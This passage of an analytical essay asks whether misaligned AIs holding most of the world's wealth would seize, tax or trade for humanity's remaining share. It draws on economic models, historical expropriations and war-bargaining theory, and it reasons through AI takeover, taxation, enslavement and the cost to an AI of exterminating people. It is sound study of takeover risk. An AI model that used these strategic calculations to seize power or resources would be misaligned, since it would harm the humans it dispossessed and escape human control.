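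He considers the objection that a superintelligence might be better than we are at giving its creations the right goals, and so could build a power-seeker whose only goal was to hand over what it gained and then switch itself off. He answers that the power-seeker could never be sure its work was finished, so it would stay on and keep gathering strength in case it was needed. The reasoning resembles Bostrom's about an AI told to make exactly a million paperclips, which keeps counting them in case it has made a mistake. It seems to show only that one simple way of writing the goal would fail, and an AI that understood the problem might find a better one.

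The other objection is more serious, and Gans leaves it open. An AI might be able to make itself stronger without changing its goal, or it might use copies of itself with exactly the same goal. It would then need no power-seeking specialist, and the original danger would return. Gans says researchers should concentrate on whether an AI can improve itself without changing its goal, and he doesn't mean his paper as a call for complacency.

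Even if Gans is right, his argument applies only to an AI that still has to gain the strength for a takeover. The AIs in the example of the last 1% already own nearly everything and may run the factories, the power grid and the armies. They could have become strong enough to rob humans by doing the work people gave them, without creating an agent they couldn't control.

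## Taking everything or leaving humans to produce

An AI strong enough to rob everyone might still leave people something, because people who have lost everything produce less. If it left them enough to keep producing, it could take part of their output every year. Thompson builds his model of superintelligence on this idea. He assumes that the AI can control any other AIs it creates, so Gans's problem of untrustworthy agents doesn't arise. In the model, the AI makes paperclips, and humans own the zinc it needs.

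Thompson starts with governments that can punish the AI and then takes away one human advantage after another.

### When humans can punish theft or move away

With a strong enough government, the AI moves first and either buys zinc at the market price or steals it. After a theft, humans can do nothing or pay to enforce the law by taking back the zinc and perhaps fining the AI or cutting off its electricity. The AI would most like to steal without being punished, but it would rather trade than be punished. It should expect punishment only if enforcement costs humans less than the theft does. In that case, it trades and humans get full value for their zinc, but otherwise it steals and goes unpunished.

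This protection could weaken if humans get poorer. If punishing the AI costs $1 million however much it steals, humans would punish a theft of $10 million but not one of $100,000. Thompson compares this to societies tolerating some crime because catching every thief would cost too much. Humans might still punish small thefts at a loss to deter later ones, but the game omits this motive because it ends after one theft.

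Next, suppose the AI is too strong for any government, but other AIs just as strong control the neighbouring territories. The game now repeats. In each period the AI can trade, steal everything or skim, which means taking little enough that people prefer to stay. Humans can accept what it does, attempt a punishment that won't work, or move some of their production to a rival's territory. They stay if the AI skims and leave for good if it ever steals everything. A patient enough AI skims, because it would lose more if they left than it would gain by stealing everything once. Humans lose something every period but keep their livelihoods.

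Thompson calls this a "market for theft". It works only if a rival takes less and the AIs don't collude. It also protects only what people can take with them. A programmer can leave the country with her skills, but a mine owner has to leave the mine behind. If AIs did most of the work and humans lived off their property, most people would, like the mine owner, be unable to take their wealth with them.

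### Bandits who settle down

If there is nowhere to flee, a single AI rules. It can trade with humans, seize everything, or tax them by taking part of what they produce each year and leaving enough that they keep producing. Nothing humans do affects the result.

The idea of a robber who prefers to tax comes from Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). Olson wondered why the Chinese warlord Feng Yu-hsiang, who taxed his subjects heavily in the 1920s, seems to have been more popular with them than the roving bandits he drove out. He argues that a roving bandit takes whatever he finds and moves on, so his victims have little reason to produce anything he could steal. A stationary bandit robs the same people every year, so if he takes only a predictable part of their income and keeps other thieves away, they work and save more, and he collects more in total.

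Olson calls the ruler's stake in his subjects' output an encompassing interest. A ruler who takes a third of all income gains a third of any increase, so he will pay for roads or policing as long as the last dollar he spends raises national income by at least three dollars. Olson compares him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, not a wolf that preys on elk. The ruler still takes as much as he can, raising taxes until a further increase would discourage so much work that he would collect less.

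Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that much of this argument treats the ruler as something like a profit-maximizer, which Stalin and Mao were not. An AI that wants only zinc fits Olson's theory better than Stalin or Mao does. An AI that ruled mainly to keep people from switching it off might be more like them, and might accept a poorer population if it was easier to control.

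The AI in Thompson's model taxes humans, so it would already have taken over. Thompson argues that an AI able to take everything might not do so, whereas Barnett argues that a rich AI wouldn't attempt takeover. Thompson says the same reasoning applies to slavery, since an AI that owned people would give them food, healthcare and education to the extent that this raised their output. It would have no such reason to support people who couldn't work.

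### How patient the AI must be

Whether the AI taxes or seizes depends on three amounts. S is what it gains by seizing everything once, T is the yearly tax, and s is the smaller amount it can take each year after a seizure, when humans have little reason to produce. With δ as the AI's yearly discount factor, taxing forever is worth

T + δT + δ²T + … = T / (1 − δ)

Seizing everything now and taking what is left in later years is worth

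S + δs / (1 − δ)

Taxing is at least as good when the first value is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s)

Suppose S = 10, T = 4 and s = 1. The AI taxes if δ is at least 6/9, or two thirds. At exactly two thirds, both choices are worth 12. If δ is 0.9, taxing is worth 40 and seizing 19. If δ is 0.5, taxing is worth 8 and seizing 11, so the AI takes everything.

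Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because backup copies would free it from any natural lifespan. But an AI that doesn't mind waiting might still want resources early so that it can invest them. If its investments grow by 30% a year, one unit now is worth 1.3 units next year, and its discount factor is 1/1.3, or about 0.77. It still taxes, though not by a wide margin. If its investments grow by 60% a year, the discount factor falls to about 0.63 and it seizes everything. (These figures assume that taxes stay at 4 a year. If human output grew, taxes would grow with it and waiting would be more attractive.)

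An insecure AI would also be less patient. Suppose its investments grow by 30%, but there is a 20% chance each year that a rival will overthrow it and take over its subjects. Its effective discount factor is then 0.77 × 0.8, or about 0.62, which is again too low. Olson makes the same point about kings. A ruler who cares only about the next year gains by confiscating any asset worth more than the tax it would yield in that year, and a ruler with no future at all behaves like a roving bandit. Olson thinks this gave subjects a selfish reason to want their king to live long.

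Some researchers propose training AIs to care only about the near future, so that they would have less reason to seek power or resist shutdown. Based on the condition, Thompson thinks this could backfire, because a powerful AI that cared only about the present would take everything at once. But Carlsmith points out that an AI also has to care about the future for long enough to carry out a takeover. So the training would be most dangerous if a short-sighted AI came to power in some other way, for instance because people put it in charge.

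A ruling AI might also limit its own power, for example by fixing the tax rate, because people who trusted it would invest more, which would let it collect more tax. Olson is less hopeful about such promises, since no judge can overrule an absolute ruler. He knows of no long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who consistently respected property and contracts.

### When humans own less

Suppose humans become ten times poorer and all three amounts shrink to a tenth, so that S = 1, T = 0.4 and s = 0.1. The ratio in the condition is then 0.6/0.9, which is still two thirds, and it would be the same if we divided all three amounts by a thousand. The size of the human share alone doesn't affect whether an AI would rather tax humans or seize what they have.

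The choice between taxing humans and taking everything also depends on what each costs the AI. It might have to spend a fixed amount each year to keep order and collect taxes, which it would save by taking everything and letting human production collapse. Or a full seizure might bring a one-off loss, because people hide or destroy what they own. The table uses invented costs to show the lowest discount factor at which the AI would tax rather than take everything.

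| Amounts at stake | No extra cost | Ruling costs 0.2 a year | Seizing costs 0.5 once |
|---|---|---|---|
| S = 10, T = 4, s = 1 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| One tenth of these | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.25 |
| One twentieth of these | 0.67 | none is high enough | any |

So poverty could make humans less safe or safer, depending on which cost is larger. In the bottom row, a yearly cost of 0.2 uses up the whole tax, and even a very patient AI seizes everything. Olson similarly argues that hunter-gatherers rarely kept slaves because captives couldn't produce enough beyond their own needs to pay for the guards.

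The table leaves out the cost of gaining control because an AI bears it whether it then taxes or seizes, but that cost does affect whether takeover is worthwhile. With a discount factor of 0.9, taxes in the top row are worth 40 over time, four times what the AI could seize at once. If the AI would otherwise get nothing from humans and takeover cost it 1, it would take over. If humans were a hundred times poorer, the taxes would be worth only 0.4 and it would leave them alone, as Barnett argues. But part of the 40 may come from wages that people have yet to earn, which the human share of wealth, h, doesn't include. If human work is still valuable, h therefore understates what an AI could gain by ruling.

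### Paying for goods that don't exist yet

In Thompson's last situation, an all-powerful AI gets only one chance to take from humans, perhaps because many AIs have weak claims to the same zinc, so it has no future taxes to protect. This time humans move first. They can mine plenty of zinc or only as much as they need themselves. If they mine plenty, the AI steals it. If they mine only what they need, it can steal that zinc, ignore them, or pay now for zinc they will mine later. In the model humans always deliver, because otherwise the AI would return and take what little they have.

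The AI pays in advance if

β ≥ I / E

where β is its discount factor for the time between payment and delivery, E is what the traded zinc is worth to it, and I is what it gets by ignoring humans and using its effort elsewhere. If E is 4 and I is 3, β must be at least 0.75. Humans then get the full gains from trade, which looks better for them than being taxed, although Thompson ranks this situation as worse for them overall. If the AI is less patient, it ignores them and they live at subsistence level.

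When humans can produce less, E falls, but I stays the same because it doesn't depend on them. If E falls to 3.5, β must be about 0.86 for paying to be worthwhile. If E falls below 3, no amount of patience is enough. Thompson adds that an AI with no use for human goods might still harm people through pollution, and that those people could pay it to pollute less. The greater the harm, the more reason they would have to pay, but very poor humans might have little to offer.

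Thompson adapts this model from *Trading with Bandits* (Leeson 2007), a study of west central Africa in the late nineteenth century. Armed caravans, typically of 70 or 80 people, came inland to get ivory, rubber and beeswax from villages. The caravans controlled the supply of guns and could escape to the coast, so they were often strong enough to rob the villagers, who could neither flee nor fight back effectively.

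Villagers protected themselves by storing very little. The rubber and wax stayed in the forest until a caravan paid for them, usually in cloth, tobacco or alcohol, which the villagers used up before anyone could steal them. They then delivered the rubber and wax slowly, sometimes over years. The debt gave a caravan a reason to keep its debtors alive and to stop other caravans from robbing them.

Leeson relies on the reports of about 20 European travellers. The travellers rarely mention such credit in the first half of the century, when slaves were a more important part of the trade, but mention it often in the second half, when ivory, rubber and wax had become more important. That timing fits his theory, because a village couldn't leave its people in the forest until someone paid for them, as it could with rubber or wax. Where wealth consisted mainly of slaves and livestock, advance payment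 worked less well, and impatient caravans went on plundering. Leeson thinks villages there demanded tribute from the more peaceful traders to make up for these losses.

The history suggests that advance payment might protect humans from an AI if the AI wanted something that only human effort could produce. Zinc still in the ground is a less convincing example than it looks, because an AI with good enough robots could take the mine and dig the zinc itself. The caravans presumably couldn't do the same with every forest they passed through.

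### Whether human work would be worth having

All of Thompson's arguments for restraint by an AI that nobody can punish assume that people produce something it wants. Thompson defends this assumption with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain if each specializes in what it gives up least to produce, even if one is better at everything. A superintelligence might mine zinc better than humans, but its computing power might be more useful for designing spacecraft. It could then do better by leaving the mining to humans.

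The forum post *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example in which a human uses 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. Both save energy if the human makes a video and trades it for two hamburgers. She gets two hamburgers for 10,000 joules instead of 20,000, and the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20. Grace (2023) argues more generally in *We don't trade with ants* that people who ask why a strong party would negotiate when it could steal are forgetting that trade creates new value.

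But the AI saves only 10 joules by trading with the human. If it stole her 10,000 joules, it could make 500 videos. Assuming that a failed attempt would lose it only the trade, stealing would be worthwhile at any chance of success above one in a thousand. The post concludes that comparative advantage gives an AI a reason to trade with people who already have some other protection, but doesn't itself protect them.

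*Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, another forum post, traces the problem to whether each side can refuse to trade. In the economist David Ricardo's example, England and Portugal trade because each does better than it would alone, and either could decline. If a dictator of England conquered Portugal, he would still want each country to make what it was relatively good at, but the theory wouldn't require him to pay the Portuguese. This doesn't refute Thompson, who uses comparative advantage only to explain why a ruler would want subjects. His argument still requires the subjects' output to be worth more than the resources they use up.

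Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argues that people might not earn enough to live on after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means technology that can replace human workers in every task. Comparative advantage implies that people could always find work at some wage, but not that the wage would buy enough food.

His argument starts from a standard formula for an economy's output:

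Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c

L is labour, K is capital such as machines, W is land, and A is the level of technology. The exponents sum to 1. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more unit of labour. AIs that can do any job add to L, so each additional worker has less capital and land to work with and produces less.

With invented exponents of 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land, a hundredfold increase in labour alone would cut wages to about 16% of their original level. If capital also grew a hundredfold, wages would fall only to about 63%, because only land would be in short supply. Technology would then need to improve by a factor of about 1.6 to bring wages back to their original level. This is why Barnett thinks wages could hold steady or rise for many years after AGI arrives.

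Barnett doesn't expect that to last, because technology can't improve forever. If productivity grew just 1% a year for 30,000 years, it would multiply by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, more AIs would compete for the same land and energy. In the past, wages couldn't stay below what people needed to live on, because workers would starve and labour would become scarce. AIs might need less energy than a person to do the same work, so they could keep working at wages on which humans would starve. He guesses there is about a one in three chance that human wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100.

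He adds that people could still live well on dividends, welfare payments or charity. His case against takeover doesn't depend on human labour being valuable either. Falling wages are a much bigger problem for Thompson's argument, in which AI spares humans because of what they produce.

*AGI will not make labor worthless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that wages will not fall so far, because humans differ enough from AIs to specialize and trade with them, and could become more productive as AIs multiply. It also assumes that humans will control the wealth AI creates and spend it on human pursuits, which would no longer be true after a takeover.

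Restrepo (2025) concludes in *We Won't be Missed* that as computing power grows, wages approach the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. Labour's share of total income falls toward zero, though some inessential work may be left to humans.

This also limits what an AI would lose by doing without human workers. Suppose a machine could do a miner's job for $5 a day, while the food, housing and land that keep the miner alive would be worth $10 a day to the AI for other uses. Keeping him at work would then cost the AI $5 a day. In Thompson's model the yearly tax would be negative, so taxing would not be better than seizing everything, however patient the AI was.

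Physical work might hold its value for longer. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) extends Restrepo's model to account for machines often needing far more computing power to see, move and handle objects than to do mathematics. If automating essential physical jobs takes enough computing power relative to the supply, humans could keep doing them for a long time, or indefinitely if the supply stays limited. A superintelligence that depended on human miners and electricians would have a strong reason to keep them healthy, but also to build better robots.

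### What a conqueror would capture

*AGI and War* considers how the fall in the value of labour affects conquest, using the United States and Mexico as an example. As long as people are the most valuable thing to capture, Mexico's land and minerals are not worth a war. People are also hard to control, so an occupation would damage the work and trade that the United States already benefits from.

The post argues that after AGI, a conqueror could kill everyone in Mexico, replace them with copies of its own AIs and keep the natural resources. The conqueror would lose little trade, because the copies could produce what the Mexicans and their machines had produced. A human government with obedient AIs would face the same temptation, so the argument doesn't require the AIs to be misaligned.

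The post probably makes conquest look too easy, since Mexico would presumably have its own AIs to defend it, and the war would still cause damage. But it shows that the patience condition depends on Thompson's assumption that an AI would get less each year after a seizure than by taxing (s < T). If the AI could run the seized mines and farms with its own machines, s might be larger. If s rose from 1 to 5 in the earlier example while T stayed at 4, the AI would get 10 immediately and 5 a year afterwards by seizing, compared with 4 a year by taxing. A more patient AI would then have even more reason to seize everything, because it would care more about the extra unit each year.

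Something similar happened to horses when engines replaced them. A commenter on the post about comparative advantage and horses says the number in the United States fell from about 20 million around 1912 to 4.5 million in 1959, and has since recovered to more than 6 million. Another suggests that we still keep them because people came to enjoy riding. A misaligned AI might have no such fondness for humans. In his essay on sunlight, Yudkowsky similarly points out that people's labour need not be worth more than the land they live on.

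Whether an AI would take the last 1% of wealth from humans depends partly on why their share fell. If AIs' wealth grew faster than theirs, people might still produce more than they do today, and an AI that came to rule them could have a good reason to keep them working. If their share fell because their labour had lost its value, an AI would have less reason to take over for their property. But if it took over for some other reason, it would lose little by taking everything they had left.

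## What AIs would lose by breaking property rules

Thompson's reasons for restraint fail if people produce nothing that an AI wants. Barnett gives another reason, which could protect even people who live entirely off their property. AIs that own a lot need other AIs to respect their ownership. If they robbed humans, they would weaken the general rule against taking property, and stronger AIs might later rob them too.

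This could be the lasting cost that Barnett's case against takeover depends on, because it doesn't shrink as humans get poorer. The AIs would be risking their own wealth, which makes up more of the world's total as the human share falls.

The rule protects only property, though, so it wouldn't stop AIs from taking control of every army and parliament. It also restrains only AIs that own property.

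### How robbing humans could backfire

Barnett expects the law to deal with an AI that robs one human. He argues that if the AIs decided together to take everything humans own, no court could stop them, but they might hold back because they would be setting a rule about how society treats its weak members. A critic objected that each AI would do better to take what it could, since its own theft would hardly affect the rule. Barnett answered that no AI could rob all humans by itself, so the AIs would have to decide together and could weigh the consequences together.

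In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi asks why the rest of the United States doesn't take Alaskans' property, which is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the constitution to allow it, and they would win any war that followed. He thinks the main reason they don't is that everybody else would wonder who was next, and would stop working and investing.

His historical example is War Communism, under which the Bolsheviks nationalized Russian industry and requisitioned the peasants' crops between 1918 and 1921. In AXRP's interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he says that industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest by 40%, and the population of Moscow and what is now St Petersburg by almost 60%. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the seizures can't explain all of these declines. The Bolsheviks were also taking property from the people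 who ran the factories and grew the grain. If humans only collected dividends, AIs could take their shares without any factory losing a worker. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, made much the same objection. The damage from seizing those shares would have to come from AIs fearing for their own property.

A simple calculation shows how large that fear would have to be. (The figures are invented.) Suppose AIs acting together own 99% of the world's wealth and can take the last 1% at no direct cost. Afterwards they own everything, but there is an added probability q that stronger AIs will one day take it all from them. Robbing humans pays if

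1 − q > 0.99

so an added risk of just over 1% is enough to deter them. If humans owned 10%, it would take an added risk of more than 10%. An AI that expected to spend half its wealth on its goal before the stronger AIs arrived would have only half as much to lose, so in the 1% case the risk would have to exceed 2%.

These thresholds are low, but q includes only the risk that robbing humans would add. If stronger AIs were going to rob the older ones anyway, or were never going to, q would be zero. The added risk might also fall as the human share falls, because taking 10% of the world's wealth from its owners would alarm every other owner, but taking 0.001% might not alarm any of them.

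### The comparison with people over 80

Barnett points out that well-functioning societies don't take all the wealth of people over 80, although younger people could easily do it. If they did, everyone else would think, "maybe I'll be next". He expects AIs to think the same way, since newer AIs would eventually make them obsolete too.

Young people have other reasons to leave the old alone, and some of those reasons may matter more. When the Nazi government killed people with severe mental illnesses and disabilities, their families resisted, and presumably few did so because they feared becoming disabled themselves. A misaligned AI would have no family ties to humans.

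Assadi doesn't want to rely much on the comparison either, because humans have special norms about old people. He argues instead that property rights depend little on human nature. Among hunter-gatherers, a successful hunter has to share his kill. If he refuses, the others ridicule and shun him, and may eventually murder him. Strong property rights came later, in large societies, because they help people who don't care about each other to coordinate. AIs might therefore adopt them without human feelings. But if the rules depend on a society's circumstances, a society of AIs might also settle on different ones.

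### A rule that exempts only humans

Young people have a reason to protect old people's property because they can expect to be old one day. AIs don't have this reason to protect human property, since no AI will ever become human. They could agree that anyone may take human property but nobody may take an AI's, and an AI would still be protected under that rule after it became obsolete.

In the interview, Filan suggested drawing the line between those who do useful work and those who don't. Assadi answers this well by imagining three kinds of AI, A, B and C, from weakest to strongest. The A AIs may be useful today, but they will eventually be useless and still have savings, which would put them in the same position as humans. They would be foolish to support a rule that lets others rob the useless. This reply doesn't work against a line between humans and AIs, because the A AIs will always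 be AIs.

Assadi writes in his essay that most ways of dividing the world into two camps never lead to war. He sees no particular reason for the division between humans and AIs to be an exception, since alliances could include both. He thinks the division would become more dangerous if AIs had no rights, because they would then share a grievance. His examples are slave revolts, including the one in Haiti, after which the country's new ruler ordered the killing of the remaining French in 1804.

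However, AIs could exclude humans from property law without fighting a war of extermination, and people have maintained similar exclusions for centuries. English common law gave a husband control of most of his wife's property, and slaveholders in the American South owned other people, while free men's property was reasonably secure. Husbands had no reason to fear that the rule for wives would be applied to them. These rules eventually ended, but they lasted for many generations without destroying the property system around them.

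A better reply to the exemption is that it might not stay limited to humans. Once humans had lost their property, the A AIs would be the weakest owners left, and the C AIs could exclude them too. Assadi quotes the poem by the German pastor Martin Niemöller that begins "first they came for". Niemöller at first supported Hitler and turned against him when the regime began to target Christians of Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation. His case shows that an exclusion can spread and that someone not yet affected may fail to foresee this, though a superintelligence might be better at predicting it.

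### Whether AIs would expect to be overtaken

All of this assumes that AIs expect to become obsolete, but they might expect to be upgraded instead. Assadi asks why humans couldn't be upgraded too, perhaps by becoming digital copies of themselves. Filan thinks AIs would have an advantage because engineers could design them from the start to be easy to upgrade, while the human brain didn't evolve to be upgraded.

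Progress might also stop, leaving a final generation of AIs that nothing can overtake. Assadi thinks even these AIs could become obsolete if demand changes. For example, the AI that is best at making one toy might lose its work when children want a different one. He admits this is very speculative.

Even if the strongest AIs were certain that nobody would overtake them, they might depend on weaker ones that lacked this certainty. In an example Filan gives, the strongest AIs do 60% of the work, weaker AIs do 40% and humans do none. Assadi says that robbing humans might lead the weaker AIs to strike or demand higher pay. Suppose the weaker AIs earn 40% of all income and human property brings in 1%. If the weaker AIs then wanted 3% more pay to make up for the new danger, the strongest AIs would lose 1.2% of all income, more than they gained from the robbery.

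Filan replied that the strongest AIs could get rid of the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the same computers. Assadi answered that the weaker AIs might destroy the computers first, and that small, cheap AIs might always be the best choice for simple, repetitive work, so somebody would have to build more of them. Both answers are plausible, but the argument, which started with retired people, now depends on how much the strongest AIs need the weakest, and nobody can know that yet.

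### When AIs need no general rule

A single AI that controlled everything, or a set of copies that shared one goal, would not need property rights. If a few different AIs owned nearly everything, they could protect one another's wealth by treaty and exclude humans.

Such treaties might be hard to enforce. Assadi discusses a "treaty bot", an AI that the parties build together to enforce their agreement. One party could secretly build in a weakness, and a less capable party might not be able to find it. He expects AIs to be better at coordinating than humans, but not so good that they don't need property rights.

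This seems right, but AIs could keep property rights among themselves while denying them to humans. Assadi answers that groups with very different abilities to coordinate usually respect each other's property when they share a legal system. Amazon has far better contracts, software and procedures than a man selling ice cream on a beach, yet his cart is safe. But the courts that protect the cart answer to voters, most of whom are more like the ice cream seller than like Amazon. If AIs ran the courts, humans would have to rely on the AIs' own interest in protecting human property.

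### When governments seize oil companies

Human governments face a similar choice when foreign companies own valuable oil fields on their territory. Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011), in *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, studied nationalizations around the world from 1960 to 2006. In a VoxEU column about an earlier version of the paper, they counted 73 cases between 1960 and 2002, most of them in the 1970s, when oil was unusually expensive.

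It isn't obvious why a high price should lead to seizure. A government could simply tax the company more when the price rose, and the company would keep investing. But the government enforces its own contracts, so, like Olson's absolute rulers, it keeps its word only while the future benefits of efficient private production are worth more than what it could take now. Suppose those benefits are worth $10 billion. A government that could gain $8 billion by seizing the fields would leave them alone, but if a temporary rise in the oil price increased the gain to $12 billion, it would seize them. (These figures are invented too.)

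The data fit this account. Nationalization was more likely when the oil price was high and when political institutions were weak, meaning the country was less democratic or its rulers faced fewer constraints. Guriev and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared each country only with itself at other times, so lasting differences between countries can't explain it.

The most relevant finding for AIs is that the amount a government stands to gain affects whether it expropriates. This gives some support to Barnett's view that a small human share would be less tempting than a large one. But these governments already controlled the territory and its police, so their behaviour is evidence about whether a ruling AI would expropriate people and offers little evidence about whether an AI would try to become the ruler.

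History gives less support to the argument about property rules. According to VoxEU, governments have seized property even though this reduced output and national income. The victims were foreign companies, so citizens who owned a house or a shop could believe that the rule protecting their own property was unchanged. AIs could make the same distinction between their property and that of humans.

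Some seizures also looked much like ordinary regulation. In December 2006, Shell had to sell control of the Sakhalin-2 oil field to the Russian state company Gazprom after an environmental agency threatened to withdraw its licence. AIs that ran a legislature could similarly raise taxes on land until no human could afford to keep any. AIs that owned land would worry about such a tax unless it applied only to humans.

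More political competition may not protect a minority from expropriation. Christensen (2010), in *Democracy and Expropriations*, built a model of voting in which constraints on rulers and competition between them have different effects. In the model, more competition makes the expropriation of foreign investors more likely where competition is weak to begin with. If AIs were most of the voters, rival politicians might compete by offering them human property, and constitutional limits on those politicians would protect humans more than a vote would.

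### Coffee and oil in Colombia

Dube and Vargas (2013), in *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, study people who take property by force, rather than governments that take it by decree, as in the oil study. They used data on guerrilla and paramilitary attacks, clashes and deaths in more than 950 Colombian municipalities from 1988 to 2005. When the world price of a product changed, they compared places that produced a lot of it with places that produced little or none.

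A higher commodity price could reduce violence by raising wages, so that fewer people would join an armed group, or increase it by creating more wealth to steal. Dube and Vargas expected the wage effect to be stronger for coffee, which takes a lot of labour to pick, and the theft effect to be stronger for oil, which employs few people.

The results matched. After the price of coffee fell by 68% between 1997 and 2003, the average coffee-growing municipality had 18% more guerrilla attacks, 31% more paramilitary attacks, 22% more clashes and 14% more deaths than places that grew none. (A draft of the study, Dube and Vargas (2008), gives the fall as 0.68 on a logarithmic scale, which means the price roughly halved.) Wages and working hours fell too. When the price of oil rose between 1998 and 2005, paramilitary attacks increased by an extra 14% in oil-producing municipalities, where local governments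 were receiving more oil revenue and armed groups were known to steal it. Coal and gold followed the same pattern as oil, while sugar, bananas, palm oil and tobacco followed the pattern of coffee.

The comparison is careful because a farmer in one Colombian municipality has almost no influence on world prices. Colombia's own coffee exports could have moved the price, so the draft also uses changes in exports from Vietnam, Brazil and Indonesia.

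The coffee result supports Barnett's emphasis on the lawful alternative, since people turned to violence when lawful work paid less. AIs with good incomes would have more to lose by breaking property rules, but copies competing for the same jobs might earn very little, like the coffee workers after the price fell.

Humans who lived off their property would be more like the oil towns, since their wealth would not depend on their work. The oil result also raises the question of how to measure the prize. In the earlier growth example, humans keep getting richer while their share of wealth falls to 1%. Their wealth becomes a small prize for AIs that own the other 99%, but a far larger one than before for a newly built AI that owns nothing.

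The study can't show whether a prize would start a war, because Colombia's civil war had been going on since the 1960s. The fighters were also people choosing between jobs, which is a very different decision from the one an AI planning a takeover would face.

### How Native Americans lost their land

The dispossession of Native Americans more closely matches the idea of a rule with an exemption. *Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples*, by Farrell, Burow and colleagues, compares the historical and present lands of tribes in what are now the 48 contiguous states, using treaties, court records, government archives and the tribes' own records. The tribes' combined land shrank by 98.9% if areas used by several tribes are counted once for each tribe, and by 93.9% if each area is counted only once. About 42% of the tribes have no officially recognized land today.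 The others hold, on average, 2.6% of the area they once had. The figures are approximate because the historical lands are known only by county.

Meanwhile, settlers bought, sold and inherited the same land with the protection of the courts. The US Supreme Court made this different treatment explicit in *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), ruling that private buyers couldn't get a valid title from Native nations because only the government could acquire their land. A settler had little reason to think the ruling endangered his own farm, since he would never belong to a tribe.

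Assadi disputes whether taking all this land was in the settlers' interest. In his account, Thomas Jefferson's policy was to persuade tribes to take up modern farming, so they would need less land and give up the rest peacefully. The Cherokees took up modern farming, and Andrew Jackson's government removed them to Oklahoma anyway. Other tribes then had less reason to trust American promises, which made the wars against them worse.

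That harm was real, but it differs from the one in Barnett's argument. It came from other tribes that could still fight, and Assadi doesn't claim that settlers lost confidence in their own property deeds. If AIs had robbed and disarmed every human, no human group could fight back.

Tribes kept losing land even after they had little left. By 1887 most tribes lived on reservations, and the Dawes Act of that year divided much of this land into individual plots. Tribes lost 90 million acres as a result, according to an often-quoted figure that Farrell and colleagues repeat. That is less than 5% of the land in the contiguous states. Settlers still wanted it because each of them owned only a small farm or none, and land owned by other settlers was of no use to a family without any. Holding only a small share of wealth would similarly give humans little protection against AIs that individually owned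 little.

One case can't show how often this happens. Assadi notes that the British didn't confiscate all property in India, where some royal families kept their lands until 1948. He considers Tasmania the most plausible example of a total seizure that benefited the takers. The Tasmanians had very simple technology and no authorities the British could negotiate with, and the colonists killed many of them and moved the survivors to a penal colony. The settlers in both places also had racial prejudices that an AI might lack, and they wanted farmland, which an AI might not need.

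Assadi concludes that humans would be in most danger if a separate, very powerful society of AIs appeared suddenly, and safer if many kinds of AI joined human institutions gradually. He puts the chance of a sudden leap, in which AIs improve their own software faster and faster, at 5 to 10%, though he calls the data behind such estimates extremely noisy. Gradual contact may protect people less than he hopes. The Cherokees signed treaties with the United States and adopted its way of farming, but they lost their land after a new government came to power and no longer wanted to keep the treaties.

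## Why the two sides might bargain, and why bargaining might fail

Most disputes between unequal sides never become wars, because war harms even the winner. If humans owned so much that an AI would otherwise try to take it, they could offer the AI part of their property in return for peace. The AI might prefer that to fighting for everything. Such agreements can fail, though, as they did for the Cherokees, who lost their land despite their treaties.

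### The bargaining range

The political scientist James Fearon published the standard model of such bargains in 1995, and *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, by the philosopher Simon Goldstein, applies it to AI. In the model, two sides want the same pot of resources. If they fight, each has some chance of taking the whole pot, but the fighting destroys part of it. If they bargain instead, they can share the part that fighting would have destroyed, so some division always gives both sides more than they can expect from war. The set of divisions that both prefer to fighting is called the bargaining range.

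Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, give a simple example in which war between humans and AIs would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has a 50% chance of winning. Each side can therefore expect 40% of the original resources from war, and both would be better off with any division that gives each more than that.

Now suppose the AI is much stronger, with a 95% chance of winning, and expects the war to cost it 3% of the total in weapons and damage (the figures are invented). Fighting is then worth 95% − 3% = 92% to the AI. It should accept any deal that gives it at least 92%, so humans can keep up to 8%. Humans have a 5% chance of winning. If they expect the war to cost them 2% of the total, fighting is worth 3% to them, and they should refuse anything less. The bargaining range runs from a human share of 3% to one of 8%, and its width is the sum of the two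 sides' costs.

The model doesn't determine where in this range the deal would fall. The most humans could hope to keep is 8%. If the AI could make a single final offer, they might get little more than 3%. They might even accept less than 3%, since most people would consider being killed in a lost war far worse than losing their property.

| AI's chance of winning | Cost of war to the AI | Most that humans could keep |
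|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3% | 8% |
| 99% | 2% | 3% |
| 99.9% | 3% | 3.1% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The last column also shows the share below which an AI would have no reason to attack, as in Barnett's argument. When humans own more than this, bargaining offers a way to avoid war. If they owned 20% and faced the AI in the top row, it would gain by attacking, but both sides would do better if humans handed over at least 12% of the total. Humans would survive, but they would lose most of their wealth without a fight.

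### What a settlement might leave people with

Barnett thinks a misaligned AI would be more likely to negotiate with humans than to exterminate them. In his view, rational parties go to war mainly when they are unsure of each other's strength, can't trust each other's promises, or want something they can't divide. He sees no good reason to expect these problems between humans and AIs. He still puts the chance that misaligned AI directly causes human extinction at around 5%, assuming AI transforms the economy this century.

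He gave that figure to a critic who replied to him on the Effective Altruism Forum. The critic is willing to assume that an AI would negotiate, but argues that the deal could still be terrible for humans. Neither side should accept less than it could get without a deal, so humans can't obtain more resources than the AI would use up in exterminating them. The AI could do that by releasing dangerous pathogens, poisoning the water or destroying food supplies, all of which would probably take far fewer resources than people need to live. The critic says that even a moderate standard of living would require much more than 0.01% of today's resources, since housing alone takes several per cent of the land.

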